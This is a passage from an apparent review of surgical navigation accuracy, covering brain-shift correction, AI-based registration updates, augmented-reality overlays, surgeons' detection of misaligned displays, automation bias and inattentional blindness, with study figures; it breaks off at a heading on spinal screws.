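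Ultrasound correction can still help in individual cases. *Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (Rai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman with a tumor close to the nerve fibers that control movement. After the surgeon had removed the tumor, the display showed those fibers running through the middle of the empty cavity, which was impossible. A commercial ultrasound correction moved them to the cavity's edge, and electrical stimulation of the tissue confirmed that they were there. The error was obvious in this case, but if the display had shown the fibers 5 mm outside the cavity, it would have been just as wrong and would have looked believable.

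There is little evidence that ultrasound changes patient outcomes. Gerard and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 operations for slow-growing gliomas, in which surgeons missed the target in 5 of the 19 operations without ultrasound and none of the 15 with it. The difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.05), and the study was retrospective, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their main criticism in the review is that researchers develop new algorithms faster than they test them prospectively. Many research groups use the same two public databases, which contain older ultrasound images.

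Deformation models are meant to correct for changes in the brain's shape, which a rigid correction can't do. The software measures how far certain points have moved and calculates how the rest of the brain must have bent. A finite-element model divides the brain into small blocks and treats it as an elastic solid. A simpler method, the thin-plate spline, fits a smooth deformation through the measured points without modeling the tissue's physics. In one study by Frisken and colleagues, partway through tumor removal, landmarks were off by 2.79 mm on average. The spline reduced this to 1.82 mm and the finite-element model to 1.37 mm. But in a second study by the same group, the spline made the alignment worse, increasing the average error between two ultrasound scans from 3.1 to 3.6 mm.

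### Checking and correcting alignment through the microscope

Surgeons can also realign the scan by hand. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* (Bopp, Corr and colleagues, 2022) reports on 293 consecutive patients operated on by one surgeon, using a microscope that draws structures from the scan over the view of the brain. The surgeon compares a drawn vessel with the real one. If they don't match, the surgeon slides or turns the drawing until they do, and the software applies the same correction to the navigation.

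All the patients had a CT-based registration. In 166 of them, the team did this before cutting the skin and measured the error at three skin markers that the software had not used. The mean target registration error (TRE) was 0.84 mm, with a range of 0.17 to 2.52 mm. This mean excludes the other 127 patients, who had the registration scan after the surgeon had opened the skull. The markers were within the scanned area around the base of the skull, so the mean does not show the error at the tumor.

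The surgeon then checked the overlay before starting to remove the tumor:

| What the surgeon compared | Patients checked | Mismatches | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of bone | 85 | 2 (2%) | 6.3 mm |
| Vessels on the cortex | 224 with usable images | 43 (19%) | 3.0 mm |
| Shape of the cortex | 40 | 2 (5%) | 5.3 mm |

Even after a very accurate type of registration, almost one in five patients with usable vessel images had a visible mismatch before tumor removal began. The rate would presumably be higher by the end of the operation, when the brain has moved further, but the series did not measure that.

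The two mismatches at bone had a mean of 6.27 mm and a standard deviation of 7.31 mm, which implies that one correction was about 1 mm and the other about 11 mm. Bone does not sag, so the frame had probably moved. Bopp and colleagues suspect that the team's handling of the frame was the cause. When the team scanned a patient after opening the skull, they replaced the sterile upper part of the frame with a non-sterile one and then changed it back, and folds of drape caught between the parts pulled on them. Changing the parts for the scan could therefore spoil the precise registration that the scan had produced.

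Bopp and colleagues call all the corrections successful, but they relied on the surgeon's visual judgment that the drawing now fit and did not independently measure the error afterward. The method also works only in the microscope's focal plane. Surgeons often look through the opening in roughly the direction the brain sinks, and movement along the line of sight barely changes how the drawing lines up. The vessels may match well even when the cortex is 5 mm lower than the navigation shows. Bopp and colleagues recommend comparing several positions and then checking the new registration with the pointer, which helps with depth at the surface.

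Correcting the display by matching the vessels at the surface moves the whole scan, which can create an error deeper down. If the surface has moved 3 mm sideways but the deep edge of the tumor hasn't moved, the correction will fix the display at the surface and introduce a 3 mm error at the deep edge, where the display had been correct. Checks at the surface won't reveal this error because the display is now accurate there.

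### AI-based updates

Most recent work tries to calculate the deformation with neural networks. *From Pre- to Intra-operative MRI* (2026), on predicting brain shift in epilepsy surgery, notes that few public datasets capture how the shift develops, which limits training and testing. Older algorithms have also been hard to outperform. In a 2024 public competition to match MRI to ultrasound after tumor removal, a conventional program came first, ahead of every machine-learning entry, with an average error of 2.87 mm.

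*What neurosurgeons need to see* (Cepeda, Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on scans from 60 patients to turn an ultrasound image into an artificial MRI. The surgeon would see this artificial image in the area that the ultrasound covers and the preoperative MRI, bent to fit, everywhere else. The artificial image can show the cavity left by the removed tumor. Bending the preoperative MRI can't, because that scan contains only the intact tumor.

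Cepeda and colleagues tested the method on 14 other patients, in whom two experts had marked 215 matching landmarks. Updating the preoperative MRI reduced its average error from 6.27 to 5.86 mm, while a conventional program reduced it to 5.85 mm. Four patients did not benefit. The process took about eight and a half minutes per patient. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not improve accuracy and say its value lies in the image it produces.

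The artificial MRI could also hide an error. An ordinary preoperative MRI is obviously out of date once the tumor is gone, as Rai's case illustrates, but the artificial one shows the cavity and looks current. Its central part takes its position from the ultrasound. The surrounding brain still comes from the old scan, as would any nerve fibers or tumor borders the surgeon had outlined on it, and these could easily be 5 or 6 mm off. The software blends the two parts at the boundary, although the edge is still visible. In the central part, the network might also draw healthy-looking tissue where tumor remains. Cepeda and colleagues measured how closely the artificial images resembled real MRI scans from the same operations, which doesn't establish whether a surgeon could find leftover tumor on them.

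To warn surgeons of possible errors, the software runs the network eight times on rotated and mirrored copies of the ultrasound and colors the image red where the results disagree. The rank correlation between this disagreement and the actual error was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. If the network makes the same mistake on all eight copies, the mistake is not marked in red. Another safeguard checks whether the calculated deformation folds the brain over itself. It found no folding in any of the 14 patients, even though the average error was almost 6 mm, so a smooth deformation, like a low FRE, does not rule out a large error at the target.

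Like the first registration, an update needs a check against something the software did not use to compute it. A second ultrasound sweep is the most practical option for deep tissue. The surgeon can lay it over the updated scan and see whether the walls of the fluid chambers and the folds of membrane between the hemispheres line up. Near nerve fibers that control movement, electrical stimulation provides a check that does not depend on the registration.

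## Do surgeons notice when navigation is wrong?

Most surgeons who use navigation believe they would quickly notice if it went wrong, but there is hardly any direct evidence on how often they do. In the closest experiments, people looked at an alignment on a screen and decided whether to accept it. Without AI advice, they were right in roughly 55% to 73% of cases. Few if any participants seem to have been surgeons, and they could only look, whereas a surgeon can often check the navigation by touching a landmark with the pointer.

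### What surgeons report

For their 2009 survey, Bahner-Heyne and colleagues wrote to the clinical heads of 292 German hospitals that specialized in ear, nose and throat surgery, neurosurgery, orthopedics or trauma. They sent each head five questionnaires to pass on to surgeons with experience of navigation. Replies came from 112 hospitals (38.4%), but 18 of those said only that they didn't use navigation. The other 94 returned questionnaires from 213 surgeons, who answered with their last five navigated operations in mind.

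Most of them said they checked the system repeatedly during long operations. But 42 (19.6%) said they did not check it again after calibrating it before the operation, and seven (3.2%) did not check it even before a critical step. Only ten (4.7%) doubted that they would notice a malfunction quickly. Fifteen (7%) said they would follow the system if it conflicted with their own assessment.

Accuracy usually declines during an operation and the display doesn't show it, so the 42 surgeons who don't repeat the check will notice the decline only if something else reveals it. *Registration Sanity Check for AR guided Surgical Interventions* recommends touching at least three landmarks that are not in a line, several times during surgery. The true share of surgeons who don't repeat the check may be higher than 19.6%, because the heads chose who received the questionnaire and people tend to report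 what they know they should do.

The 7% should not be read as the rate of automation bias. Some of those 15 surgeons may check the display before they side with it. The question also covers only conflicts that the surgeon has noticed. After an hour of watching the screen, a surgeon's own sense of where the instrument is may come largely from the screen, in which case the two will agree even when both are wrong. What people say about trust is also a poor predictor of what they do. Skitka's students, for example, underestimated their aid's accuracy but often followed it when reliable instruments contradicted it.

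### Why confidence is not a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of wrong displays that surgeons notice divided by the number of wrong displays they encounter. Surgeons can remember the ones they noticed, but they usually don't know how many they missed.

Suppose navigation was off by 3 mm or more in 20 of a surgeon's operations. She noticed the error in five of them, and the other 15 patients recovered without any problem. Her detection rate is 25%, but as far as she knows she has caught every error. She would have the same memories if there had been only five errors. Only an injury or a scan after surgery is likely to correct her impression, and she may attribute an injury to difficult anatomy.

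The word "malfunction" is also very broad. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues give the example of a system loaded with the wrong patient's data, which should be much easier to spot than a 4 mm shift. Surgeons who expect to notice any malfunction could therefore catch the wrong data but miss the shift.

### Judging an alignment by eye

To test whether surgeons notice errors, researchers need cases where they know the true position. A group at Johns Hopkins University has run several such experiments, mostly on 2D/3D registration, which aligns a CT scan with X-rays taken during the operation. The software computes what an X-ray of the scanned bone would look like from a given position, compares it with the real X-ray, and adjusts the position until the two match. A person then views the outline of the computed image over the real X-ray and decides whether to accept the match, perhaps just before a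 robot drills.

Two rates describe how well people detect wrong alignments. The hit rate is the share of wrong alignments they reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct alignments they reject. Both are needed because someone who rejected every alignment would have a perfect hit rate but would not help tell wrong alignments from correct ones. Overall accuracy combines the two rates and also depends on how many alignments are wrong.

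In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) showed 22 people 12 pelvic X-rays with simulated errors of different sizes. They compared a plain outline with two displays that added hints, either circles around areas of possible mismatch or arrows from the outline to features that might fit it better. People did better than guessing with all three displays, and the hints helped. Arrows gave the highest accuracy (65.1%) when all displays shared one cut-off for an acceptable registration, but circles did (70.4%) when each display had its own. Since the order depends on the cut-off, the experiment gives little reason to prefer one kind of hint to the other. Even at the highest accuracy, people misjudged about three alignments in ten.

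People did no better with an overlay in a headset. Gu, Martin-Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of visualization paradigms on the detectability of spatial misalignment*, had 12 participants look at a model shoulder with a virtual shoulder socket drawn on it. Each participant judged 36 alignments and got 58.33% right on average. The socket appeared as a wireframe, a silhouette or a heatmap colored by the remaining registration error. Only the heatmap did significantly better than chance (p = 0.007), although the differences between the three were small. Only one participant liked the heatmap best, and half preferred the wireframe. In a real operation, the heatmap's colors would depend on the system's own measure of fit, which is a poor guide to the error at the target, a weakness this experiment could not expose.

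### Where people look

In *Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, 2024), the Johns Hopkins group tracked people's eyes during the pelvic X-ray task. The 22 participants had a background in medical imaging, image processing or both, and the paper does not identify any as surgeons. The software divided each X-ray into patches and gave more weight to the patches where the real and computed images differed most. People who looked at these patches more often and for longer judged the size of the error more accurately. How widely they spread their gaze, or how they moved it between patches, made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

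If this result holds up, an eye tracker could warn that someone had approved a registration without looking at the places most likely to reveal an error. But the researchers had to discard data from 12 of the 22 participants, often because they had moved or their glasses interfered with the tracker. Largely for this reason, one peer reviewer of *Misjudging the Machine* initially leaned toward rejecting the paper, but changed to a weak acceptance after the researchers replied. Part of the correlation could also come from the images rather than from how people inspected them. Badly misaligned images contain more mismatch, so they may produce higher weighted scores even if people look at them in the same way, and large errors may also be easier to judge.

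### Does a realistic operating room help?

*Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are careless in an office because nothing is at stake. All 21 volunteers, from a local university, practiced on six X-rays of vertebrae in an office. Half then judged six more in the office, and the others judged six more in a mock operating room, where a robot carrying a surgical wire moved toward a draped dummy each time they accepted a registration. The researchers excluded three people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood which setting they were in, leaving nine in each group with an average age of about 24. The paper does not mention any surgeons or give the size of the misalignments.

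People in the mock operating room felt that their decisions had more impact than people in the office did, and they clicked to inspect the overlay about twice as often (11.0 clicks versus 5.5). Their accuracy was 73%, versus 70% in the office, but the groups were too small to estimate this difference precisely. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 14 points worse to 20 points better in the mock operating room.

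The paper also reports sensitivity and specificity, but it doesn't define whether a "positive" is a wrong registration or a correct one. The hit and false-alarm rates could therefore be either of these:

| Setting | If "positive" means a wrong registration | If "positive" means a correct registration |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 57% hits, 17% false alarms | 83% hits, 43% false alarms |
| Mock operating room | 70% hits, 23% false alarms | 77% hits, 30% false alarms |

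On either reading, people in the mock operating room accepted between about a quarter and a third of the wrong registrations, even though they felt more pressure to be careful. More clicking may have helped so little because each click showed the same overlay on the same X-ray, so repeating the check gave them no new information about the error.

### Adding an AI second opinion

In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to accept registrations of the pelvis with a mean target registration error (TRE) below 2 mm and reject the rest. The model alone was right 76% of the time. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged registrations with no help, with the model's verdict, and with the verdict plus an explanation. The explanation highlighted the image regions that led to the verdict and indicated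 whether the model was certain.

Participants' accuracy was 54.7% alone, 71% with the AI's verdict and 68% with the explanation. The researchers weighted these figures to match the mix of cases in the full test set. Participants did well when the AI was right but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. They rated the version with explanations as more trustworthy, although they were no more accurate with it than with the verdict alone. With five people and 12 cases per condition, the difference between 71% and 68% is not meaningful.

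The test set makes these figures hard to apply to surgery. About 72% of its registrations were bad, so rejecting every one would have scored slightly higher than people did with AI advice. The AI accepted about 26% of the bad registrations, and these were the cases in which a human check could have prevented harm. The 2 mm limit also made the task difficult, since the eye can hardly distinguish an error of 1.9 mm from one of 2.1 mm. People would presumably detect 10 mm errors much more reliably, but these results don't show how quickly detection improves as errors get larger.

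A revised version of the paper, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), is more positive about people working with AI. It reports that these human-AI teams had better sensitivity, precision and specificity than "standalone approaches", though the AI alone still had the highest accuracy. At least some of that improvement must be over people working alone, because a team that beat the AI on both sensitivity and specificity in the same cases would also have beaten it on accuracy.

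### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to secretly shift the navigation display by a known amount partway through a surgeon's operation on a model or cadaver. Researchers would leave landmarks within reach and record whether the surgeon noticed, how long it took, and what the surgeon did next. They would need to vary the size of the shift and include operations with no shift to count false alarms. Few such experiments exist, and they have not produced a reliable detection rate for practicing surgeons.

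Some other simulations compare people with and without working guidance, which measures whether guidance helps but gives little information about what happens when it fails. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, tested whether an overlay makes surgeons miss unexpected findings, rather than whether surgeons notice when the overlay is in the wrong place.

One important weakness of the experiments on judging alignments is that the researchers told participants to look for errors and judge every image. Surgeons get no such regular prompts, and a surgeon whose last 50 registrations were fine has little reason to question the display. This would tend to make detection worse in surgery than in the laboratory, but a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy and ability to touch the patient should make it better. Without the direct experiment, we can't tell which effect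 is larger.

### Wrong advice in mammography

Better evidence on how experts respond to wrong advice comes from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

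Experience helped, but very experienced readers still misread more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, so nobody could have predicted from their ordinary performance how differently they would handle wrong advice. Similarly, a junior and a senior surgeon might place instruments equally well with accurate navigation, but only the senior one might notice when the navigation drifts.

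These figures probably overstate how much of the drop was due to the advice. They compare cases with correct suggestions to cases with incorrect ones, but don't show how the same radiologists would have read the second set without suggestions. Some would have made mistakes anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the evidence of harm from relying on AI as a signal from single or design-limited studies that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Sánchez also describes a randomized trial with almost 106,000 participants in which AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. As with Skitka's aid, better results overall don't rule out new errors when the advice is wrong.

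Experience may also depend on having worked without the aid. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely, though this design can't rule out other causes. The surgeons in the German survey also expected navigation to hinder trainees in developing a sense of position, but saw no such risk to their own skills. If they are right, future senior surgeons may be less able to catch a wrong display than today's are. Warning people about the problem may not be enough, since Sánchez also reports a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

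### What differs in surgery

The mammography result probably applies better to AI labels on surgical video than to a tracked pointer. A label, like a suggested mammogram reading, is an interpretation of an image, and the doctor has to check it mostly against that same image. A pointer shows a position, which the surgeon can often check by touching bone, without interpreting a subtle image. Deep in soft tissue, touch may provide very little information, and the surgeon's situation is then more like the radiologist's.

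Live anatomy also gives the surgeon more chances to notice an error than an unchanging image like a mammogram would, because the surgeon keeps exposing new structures that may not match the display. A surgeon with a 30% chance of noticing a shift at each of five such moments would notice it 83% of the time if the chances were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who has explained away the first mismatch as unusual anatomy will find it easier to explain away the second. Bleeding and swelling can also make the anatomy look different from the scan even when the navigation is correct.

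Time pressure discourages surgeons from checking the navigation. The surgeons in the survey reported less effort and frustration with navigation but higher mental demands and more time pressure. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues attribute these increases to the extra steps and information. Touching three landmarks again adds another step and will usually reveal no error.

Finally, a surgeon may act on the display within seconds and can't take back a cut, whereas a second radiologist can reread a mammogram the next day, and an abnormal reading normally leads to more tests before anyone operates. Knowing this might make surgeons more careful, though there was little sign in the mock operating room that care alone improves detection. Noticing an error late can also be almost as bad as not noticing it, so a detection study should count it as a miss if a surgeon realizes that the display is off only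 after drilling into a nerve.

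## Do augmented-reality overlays make surgeons miss other things?

A correctly aligned overlay can still lead a surgeon to miss something in plain view. In a 2013 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 12 of 17 surgeons and trainees with an ordinary endoscope view noticed at least one of two unexpected things in a cadaver model. Only 1 of 15 with an overlay did so, although that group steered to the target more accurately. Three later experiments gave mixed results, partly because they did not all compare the overlay with the same thing.

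### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness is failing to see a visible but unexpected thing because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between players in white shirts, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers that looked for the same effect in clinical work. In one, 20 of 24 radiologists searching CT scans for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

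A surgeon can look at the tissue while paying attention to the graphics, which weakens the common argument that overlays help by keeping the surgeon's eyes on the patient instead of on a separate screen. An overlay also gives the surgeon a precise, absorbing task, such as keeping the instrument's tip inside an outline, and a loose screw next to the outline is irrelevant to that task. Similarly, pilots with head-mounted displays kept closer to the planned flight path but more often missed critical events that they did not expect.

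A surgeon who trusts a misaligned overlay can make a commission error, which better registration or a landmark check could prevent. Neither would help a surgeon who misses a screw beside an accurately placed outline. Missing the screw is closer to an omission error, but it can happen even to a surgeon who knows the overlay marks only arteries and nerves and expects no warning about anything else.

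A solid overlay may also cover the screw. Missing the screw is then not inattentional blindness, because it is no longer fully visible, and making the graphics transparent should fix the problem.

### Four surgical experiments

Dixon and colleagues asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a model. Some saw only the camera view, while others also saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The model contained a screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it. Afterward, the researchers asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether participants had noticed anything unusual to whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual when first asked, but more did when the questions were more specific.

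In 2014 the same group repeated the task with 50 surgeons and experienced residents. This time everyone had navigation, either drawn on the endoscope view or shown on a second monitor.

Marcus and colleagues (2015) tested 50 medical students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope. Participants moved a probe through a model head to find an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The unexpected item was a surgical clip. Ten participants had no guidance, ten had the usual three scan views on a separate screen, and the other thirty each had one of three overlays.

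Hughes-Hallett and colleagues (2015) showed 73 surgeons and residents a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid overlay. A swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the center. About half of the participants had to count the movements of two instruments, while the rest only watched.

Hults and colleagues give the number of people who noticed each item:

| Experiment | Display | Noticed the unexpected item |
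|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Plain endoscope view | Screw 7 of 17, nerve 7 of 17 |
| | Overlay | Screw 1 of 15, nerve 0 of 15 |
| Dixon and colleagues, 2014 | Navigation on a second monitor | Screw 15 of 25, nerve 0 of 25 |
| | Overlay | Screw 8 of 25, nerve 1 of 25 |
| Marcus and colleagues, 2015 | No guidance | Clip 9 of 10 |
| | Scan views on a separate screen | Clip 4 of 10 |
| | Solid overlay | Clip 2 of 10 |
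| | Wire-mesh overlay | Clip 4 of 10 |
| | Transparent overlay, on demand | Clip 4 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, 2015 | No overlay | Swab 7 of 24, suture 22 of 24 |
| | Wireframe overlay | Swab 7 of 24, suture 22 of 24 |
| | Solid overlay | Swab 5 of 25, suture 22 of 25 |

The first Dixon experiment and the Marcus experiment both found that people noticed much less with guidance than without it, and chance is unlikely to explain either result. But in the Marcus experiment, people with scan views on a separate screen missed the clip as often as people with the wire mesh, which suggests that following any guidance takes attention away from the rest of the scene.

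The second Dixon experiment is a better test of the overlay itself, because both groups had the same navigation information. Fewer people noticed the screw when the information was on the endoscope view (32% versus 60%), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). Only one of the 50 participants noticed the nerve, so it may have been too hard to see to be a useful test of attention.

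Part of the drop in the Marcus experiment may also have a simpler explanation. People without guidance took longer to find the aneurysm, so they probably saw more of the model and had the clip in view for longer. Guidance that takes a surgeon straight to the target may mean the surgeon sees less of the anatomy, which could be just as dangerous but would need a different remedy.

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found almost no effect of the overlay. They attribute the difference from Dixon's result to workload, because Dixon's participants had to keep the tracked probe in the camera's line of sight, while their own watched a video and had no equipment to manage. Workload did matter in their experiment, where only 3 of the 39 people who were counting instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. The overlay may also have had little effect because participants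 didn't need it and could ignore it, which a surgeon steering by an overlay can't do.

The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With either overlay, 12 of 49 people noticed the swab, compared with 7 of 24 without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 26 percentage points lower with an overlay to 17 points higher.

### Is the gain in accuracy worth the loss?

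In the first Dixon experiment, the overlay group navigated more accurately but noticed much less. In the second, the overlay group navigated no better than the group with a second monitor, perhaps because both had the same information. Any loss in noticing therefore came without an improvement in navigation. All the forms of guidance that Marcus and colleagues tested improved precision and shortened the task.

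Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often something unexpected is in view. Suppose a dangerous surprise is in view in 1% of operations and, as in the first Dixon experiment, the share of surgeons who notice it falls from 71% to 7%. Surgeons would then miss 0.64 more surprises per 100 operations. If a missed surprise and a targeting error are equally serious, the overlay does more good than harm as long as it prevents more than 0.64 targeting errors per 100 operations. An overlay could easily achieve this where targeting errors are common. It would be much less likely to do more good than harm where surgeons rarely miss the target anyway, or in repeat surgery, where scarring and old hardware make surprises more frequent.

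### Is it really inattentional blindness?

Hults and colleagues argue that most of the medical studies do not clearly isolate inattentional blindness. They set three criteria:

- The object must be entirely unexpected. If there are several, the researchers must report how many people noticed the first one they came across, because someone who has found one odd object may start looking for others.
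- People must be able to do the main task without detecting the object.
- The researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking about it or by recording an action that clearly reveals it.

The Marcus experiment comes closest, with a single unexpected object, a clip, that was irrelevant to finding the aneurysm. Hults and colleagues criticize the paper for saying only that the researchers prompted participants, not how they decided who had noticed the clip. The experiment also had only ten people in each group, all beginners with an endoscope.

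Both Dixon experiments don't meet the first criterion because they used two objects and did not report which one people noticed first. Hults and colleagues also object that it is unclear which of the four questions was the main measure. But the objection about two objects makes little difference to the 2013 result. Whichever object people noticed first, 12 of 17 noticed at least one without an overlay, compared with 1 of 15 with an overlay. Of those 12, seven noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve, so only two noticed both. Having two objects gave everyone two chances, which probably raised both rates, but it can't explain the gap between them.

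The same objection is much more damaging to the Hughes-Hallett study. Of the 73 participants, 66 noticed the suture and 19 noticed the swab, so at least 12 of those 19 must have noticed both. Many of them may have seen the suture first and then looked for anything else. Participants who only watched the video also had no main task to hold their attention, and surgeons might reasonably expect to see swabs and sutures in an operation.

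Even the Dixon experiments may have measured divided attention, in which people miss something they were partly looking out for, rather than failure to notice something truly unexpected. Surgeons know that anatomy varies and may always keep some attention free for surprises. The difference doesn't matter to the patient, but it affects which remedies are likely to work. People who do well on tests of attention also tend to do well when they have to divide it, so hospitals might be able to select or train surgeons for this. By contrast, a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little relationship between cognitive ability and noticing truly unexpected objects. Experience didn't clearly help in either Dixon experiment, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

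### Aligned from the front, wrong in depth

Surgeons can also misjudge how deep an overlay's graphics are, a problem unrelated to attention. As with the vessels drawn in Bopp's microscope, an overlay at the wrong depth can still line up with the tissue from where the surgeon is standing. If it is too deep by a distance $d$ along that line of sight, it appears off by $d\sin\theta$ when viewed from an angle $\theta$ to one side. An overlay that is 10 mm too deep looks only 1.7 mm off when the surgeon leans over to view it from 10 degrees to the side, and 5 mm off from 30 degrees.

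Even when a headset draws the overlay at the correct depth, the surgeon may perceive it at a different one. Fischer, Potts and colleagues (2025), in *AR Surgical Navigation With Surface Tracing*, identify two causes. First, the surgeon's eyes turn inward as if the graphic were at arm's length but have to focus at the fixed distance of the headset's display, so the two distance cues conflict. Second, a see-through headset can't properly hide graphics behind real tissue, so a target deep in the brain appears on top of the scalp. People normally perceive an object that covers another as the closer of the two.

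After surgeons remove a tumor, a pathologist may find cancer at the edge of the specimen, and the surgeon then has to find the matching spot in the wound and cut out more tissue. Yang, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization*, had five surgeons and residents find such spots on the cheek and scalp of cadavers. The average error was 21.4 mm with only a verbal description, 16.1 mm when participants could also examine the specimen, and 6.2 mm with a headset that marked the spots with green spheres.

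In interviews, participants said the graphics were about 1 to 2 mm off sideways for spots around the rim of the wound, but up to 1 cm off in depth for spots at the bottom. These are impressions of different targets, so they don't show how far off a single overlay was in each direction. Some of the 1 cm may also have been real error in where the graphics were placed. The headset's alignment with the head was off by at most 4.4 mm at the landmarks the researchers tested, but the software also had to reshape the scan of the shrunken specimen to fit the wound, which left an average error of 7.6 mm on the cheek. Participants had fewer visual cues for the deep spots, where they saw only the spheres. At the rim they also saw a transparent image of the specimen, although some had trouble seeing the overlay's edges from the side, the view a surgeon would need to detect an error in depth.

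Touch can correct part of the error. In a small experiment reported in *End-to-End assessment of AR-assisted neurosurgery systems* (Bagheri, Piri and colleagues, 2023), users pointed at marked spots on a hologram of a head. They were off by 12.8 mm on average when the hologram floated in empty space and 7.0 mm when the real model was there to stop the probe. Soft tissue deep in the brain would not stop an instrument this way.

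Fischer and colleagues tried to remove the need for surgeons to judge depth by eye. Seven neurosurgeons and residents and two engineers each placed 12 simulated brain catheters in model heads. For half of the placements, the headset showed only a fixed line along the planned path. For the other half, it also tracked the catheter and showed its distance from the target as a number, with an arrow for correcting its direction. The median depth error was 14.5 mm with the line alone and 2.2 mm with tracking. The error at the entry point fell much less, from 3.2 to 2.3 mm, as one would expect if the main difficulty was judging depth. Several of the researchers have a stake in a company developing the system, and the model heads could not reproduce brain shift.

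### Headsets compared with conventional navigation

In *Accuracy and efficiency of drilling trajectories with augmented reality versus conventional navigation*, Li, Drobinsky and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized crossover trial with 12 surgeons, 12 students and 12 engineers. Each drilled planned holes in a foam block with a headset and with a conventional monitor. The headset showed a virtual copy of the block and drill beside the real block, so the display was not strictly an overlay.

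| Measure | Headset | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sideways error | 1.11 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Error in angle | 1.11° | 0.73° |
| Error in depth | 1.27 mm | 0.52 mm |
| Time to drill | 12.2 s | 15.3 s |
| Usability score out of 100 | 78 | 65 |
| Participants who preferred it | 27 of 36 | 9 of 36 |

Sideways error did not differ significantly, but drilling with the headset was significantly less accurate in angle and depth. Participants still rated their drilling as more accurate with the headset. The largest depth errors occurred mainly with the headset and when people drilled fast. Surgeons were less enthusiastic about the headset than the other participants were, with seven of the 12 surgeons preferring it.

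The studies by Li, Yang and Fischer and their colleagues did not test whether people missed unexpected events. The Yang and Fischer studies also compared their systems with verbal descriptions and a fixed overlay, not with conventional navigation. One complaint about the headset in Li's trial was that it made people concentrate on the hologram instead of the patient, while one about the monitor was that they had to keep looking back and forth. A surgeon could prefer the headset because it avoids these glances and still notice less of what happens in the wound. Researchers could test this fairly easily by placing one unexpected object in the model on the last trial and asking about it afterward.

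### Wireframes, fading and switching off

The obvious remedy is to use graphics that cover less tissue. Marcus and colleagues tested a wireframe and, separately, partly transparent graphics that appeared only on demand. Four of ten people in each group noticed the clip, compared with two of ten with the solid overlay. A difference of two people could easily be chance, and all three groups did much worse than the group without guidance. Adding the swab results from the Hughes-Hallett study brings the totals to 11 of 34 people who noticed the unexpected item with a wireframe and 7 of 35 with a solid overlay, a difference that could still easily be chance. Thinner graphics are a sensible choice because they hide less, but there is no good evidence that they free up much attention.

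Moving the guidance to a second monitor may help, judging by the second Dixon experiment, but in the Marcus experiment, people with a separate screen did no better than those with the wire mesh.

None of the four experiments tested turning the overlay off at fixed points in an operation. The closest was the on-demand overlay, but it let users choose when to look, and they have no particular reason to switch off the graphics when something unexpected is in view. A fixed routine might work better, such as turning the overlay off and inspecting the plain view before each irreversible step. During the pause, surgeons would be looking for surprises instead of following the guidance, and people are most likely to see surprises when they are looking for them.

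Reducing the surgeon's other work has better evidence behind it than any change in how the overlay is drawn. Dropping the counting task raised the share of people who noticed the swab from 8% to 47%, although they were watching a video rather than operating. In an operation, someone else could manage the tracking equipment and call out routine readings. Hults and colleagues also suggest review by people with different goals or expectations. In the operating room, an assistant with no target to steer toward could watch the endoscope picture without the overlay.

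Remedies for poor depth perception could make inattention worse. The live numbers and arrows in Fischer's system helped greatly with depth, but they also gave the surgeon more to watch. The median time to insert a catheter rose from 25.5 to 48 seconds, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). If people spent the extra time watching the numbers, they may have been even less likely to notice anything else.

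## What happens when guidance for a spinal screw is wrong?

Spinal surgery has unusually good evidence on what happens when guidance is wrong, because a CT scan shows where each screw ended up. An error of 3 mm can put a screw through the wall of the bone. Most misplaced screws cause no lasting harm, and surgeons find and move many of them during the same operation. Navigation probably reduces the number of patients who need further surgery on their screws, but the evidence is mostly retrospective and is weaker for robots.

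### Freehand, navigated and robot-guided screws

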